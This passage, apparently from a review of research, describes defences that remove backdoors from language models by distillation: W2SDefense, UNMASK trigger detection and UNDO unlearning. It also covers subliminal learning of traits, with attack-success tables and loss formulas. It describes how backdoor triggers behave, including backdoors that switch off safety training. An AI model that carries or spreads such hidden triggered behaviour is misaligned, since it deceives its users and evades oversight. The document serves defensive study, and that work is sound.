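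A student's backdoor can also work in fewer trigger positions than its teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end still refused 44% to 89% of the time when the trigger appeared inside the request, but their students refused only 10% to 14% of the time. A tester who tried only that position would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

### A small clean teacher for a large backdoored student

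Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, reverse the usual roles. The backdoored model is the student, and the teacher is a much smaller model that the defender trusts. Their method, W2SDefense, works as follows:

1. Download a clean copy of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and train all its weights on clean, labelled data for the task.
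2. Add a layer to BERT so that its internal features have the same dimensions as the student's.
3. Train the backdoored model on the same data to predict the labels and match the teacher's outputs and features.

Step 3 uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights *W* and trains two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, whose scaled product is added to *W*. The number of columns in *B* is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complex changes. With h for the features in each model's last layer, the loss is:

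α · CE(q(x), y) + β · T² · KL(p(x) ‖ q(x)) + γ · mean((h_student − h_teacher)²)

Zhao and colleagues tested it on LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, mostly as text classifiers. Two of their datasets, SST-2 (film reviews) and AG's News (news articles), also appeared in the tests of BeDKD. The averages over the three models were:

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, LoRA alone (%) | Attack success, W2SDefense (%) | Clean accuracy, LoRA alone and W2SDefense (%) |
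|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare characters | 97.5 | 5.2 | 96.0, 96.2 |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | 91.1 | 10.2 | 96.1, 95.6 |
| SST-2, sentence structure | 19.8 | 15.7 | 96.1, 95.8 |
| AG's News, rare characters | 93.4 | 7.7 | 92.8, 91.9 |
| AG's News, fixed sentence | 93.9 | 16.6 | 93.2, 91.3 |
| AG's News, sentence structure | 89.2 | 33.6 | 92.4, 92.2 |

The method hardly affected accuracy and removed most of the backdoors with visible triggers. Backdoors triggered by sentence structure were harder for it to handle, as they were for BeDKD's filter. On SST-2, ordinary LoRA training had already weakened this type of backdoor, so there was little left to remove.

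Most of the benefit came from matching features. With the fixed-sentence trigger on SST-2, attacks still succeeded 83% to 100% of the time after training on labels alone, and 69% to 91% after adding output distillation. Adding feature matching instead of output distillation reduced the success rate to between 5% and 33%. The output term had a weight of at most 0.2 and the labels at least 1, so this test does not show that output distillation would fail with a larger weight.

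W2SDefense was also tested on two tasks with generated answers. On summaries of Chinese radiology reports, where the backdoor made Qwen2.5 write that there was no special concern, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 95.62% to 0.19%. On mathematical problems, where the attacker wanted the answer 0, the rate fell to about 3%. In both tests, the backdoor had a single fixed target and the defender had clean data for the exact task. A general assistant does thousands of tasks, and it would be much harder to find a small teacher good enough to guide it on all of them.

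### Finding the trigger first

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, do without a clean teacher. Masked diffusion models start with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. They can also fill in a blank in the prompt, which helps a defender locate a trigger. The method, UNMASK, blanks out each word or word fragment in turn and multiplies two measurements:

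- Influence: how much the model's predictions for the answer change without the token.
- Independence: m / (m + c), where *c* is the probability that the model gives the missing token from the rest of the prompt, and *m* is its probability when the whole prompt is blank.

If someone inserts "sudo", a computer command, into a request for a soup recipe, the word might have an m of 0.001 and a c of 0.00001, which gives an independence of 0.99. The word "soup" might have an m of 0.0001 and a c of 0.2, which gives an independence of 0.0005. Both words may strongly influence the answer, but only "sudo" is out of place in the request.

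The defender then makes two copies of the backdoored model, a fixed teacher and a student. The teacher sees a clean prompt *x*, and the student sees both *x* and *x\**, the same prompt with the trigger inserted:

loss = KL(p(x) ‖ q(x\*)) + KL(p(x) ‖ q(x))

The first term directly trains the model to answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, which ordinary distillation on clean data does not do. The second term preserves the model's answers to clean prompts.

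Wang and colleagues applied this to 40 backdoored models with 512 unlabelled prompts. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of clean answers, rated from 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56. Backdoors that switched off a model's safety training were the most persistent, but succeeded only 4% to 5% of the time afterwards.

UNMASK searches prompts for triggers, so the defender can start only once a prompt containing the trigger has arrived. It picked out the right token in at least 94% of triggered prompts in every group of tests. It also detected most multi-token triggers, but a writing style used as a trigger has no single token to blank out. The method would need changes to work with conventional language models, which write from left to right and cannot directly fill in a blank in the prompt.

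The largest conventional language model in these removal experiments is Qwen2.5-14B, with 14 billion parameters. On SST-2, W2SDefense reduced attack success against it from 100% to 3.41%, with clean accuracy at 96.76%. The diffusion model LLaDA2.0-mini is slightly larger, with 16 billion parameters, but uses only a fraction of them for each token. UNMASK reduced attack success against it from 99% to 0%.

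### Does a new set of weights make removal last?

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether an unwanted capability stays removed after further training. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing a capability, but a little fine-tuning often brings it back.

Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, with Korean as the capability to remove, and a second model, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages. One started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students behaved almost exactly like the oracle after this training. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model relearned it much faster, while the other was about as slow as the oracle. They found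 the same with arithmetic, where the unwanted capability was multiplication and division.

A defender has no oracle, so they replaced it with the bilingual model after ordinary unlearning. A student with random starting weights again relearned far more slowly than its teacher. Training such a student is expensive, and their cheaper method, UNDO, only damages the existing weights before distillation:

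θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, α is the fraction of each original weight to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a little noise. A higher α made relearning slower but required more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

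The advantage was smaller on a realistic test. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text.

These results suggest that a student with new weights would also keep less of a hidden backdoor than a repaired copy. Pang and colleagues replaced part of an image classifier's weights for a similar reason. But Lee and colleagues knew what they wanted to remove and had examples of it, so they could first suppress it in the teacher. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot do this, and new weights do not help if the distillation data still contains prompts with the trigger.

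### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

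The effect usually requires teacher and student to share a base model. A simplified calculation shows why that helps. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the base model's weights by a small amount *d* to make the teacher. On an input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about g(x)·d, where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small step towards the teacher's output changes its own weights by η(g(x)·d)g(x), where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

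η · (g(x)·d)² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if *x* is a list of numbers. A student with a different base model has different gradients, so the result no longer holds. (The calculation does not directly cover a teacher that has only received an instruction, because its weights have not changed.)

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. With Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves depended on the rank of the LoRA matrices:

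| | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with "wolf" (%) | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

At rank 32, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA, at least in the openly available models they could examine. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect more consistently in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

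Mansurov and colleagues also tried to pass a backdoor through number sequences. Students trained on the numbers as text refused triggered prompts no more often than untrained models. A well-hidden backdoor alters a model's predictions only when the trigger is present, whereas a preference for wolves can slightly alter them everywhere. In the calculation above, the part of *d* that stores such a backdoor adds nothing to g(x)·d on a clean input, so the student can't learn the backdoor from that input.

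Real backdoors are not perfectly hidden, so the choice of student matters. An exact copy of a suspect model starts with the backdoor. A fresh copy of the base model does not, but it shares the teacher's starting point and may pick up traces of the backdoor especially easily. In the tests by Mansurov and colleagues, the students that were the same size as their teachers apparently started as fresh copies of the base model. When they learned from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions, they refused an average of 28% (Qwen) and 54% (Gemma) of triggered prompts, compared with 11% and 31% for smaller students. The smaller students also had less capacity, so the shared starting point may not be the whole reason for the difference. When the same-size students learned only from the teacher's answers to those questions, they refused no more than 3% of triggered prompts.
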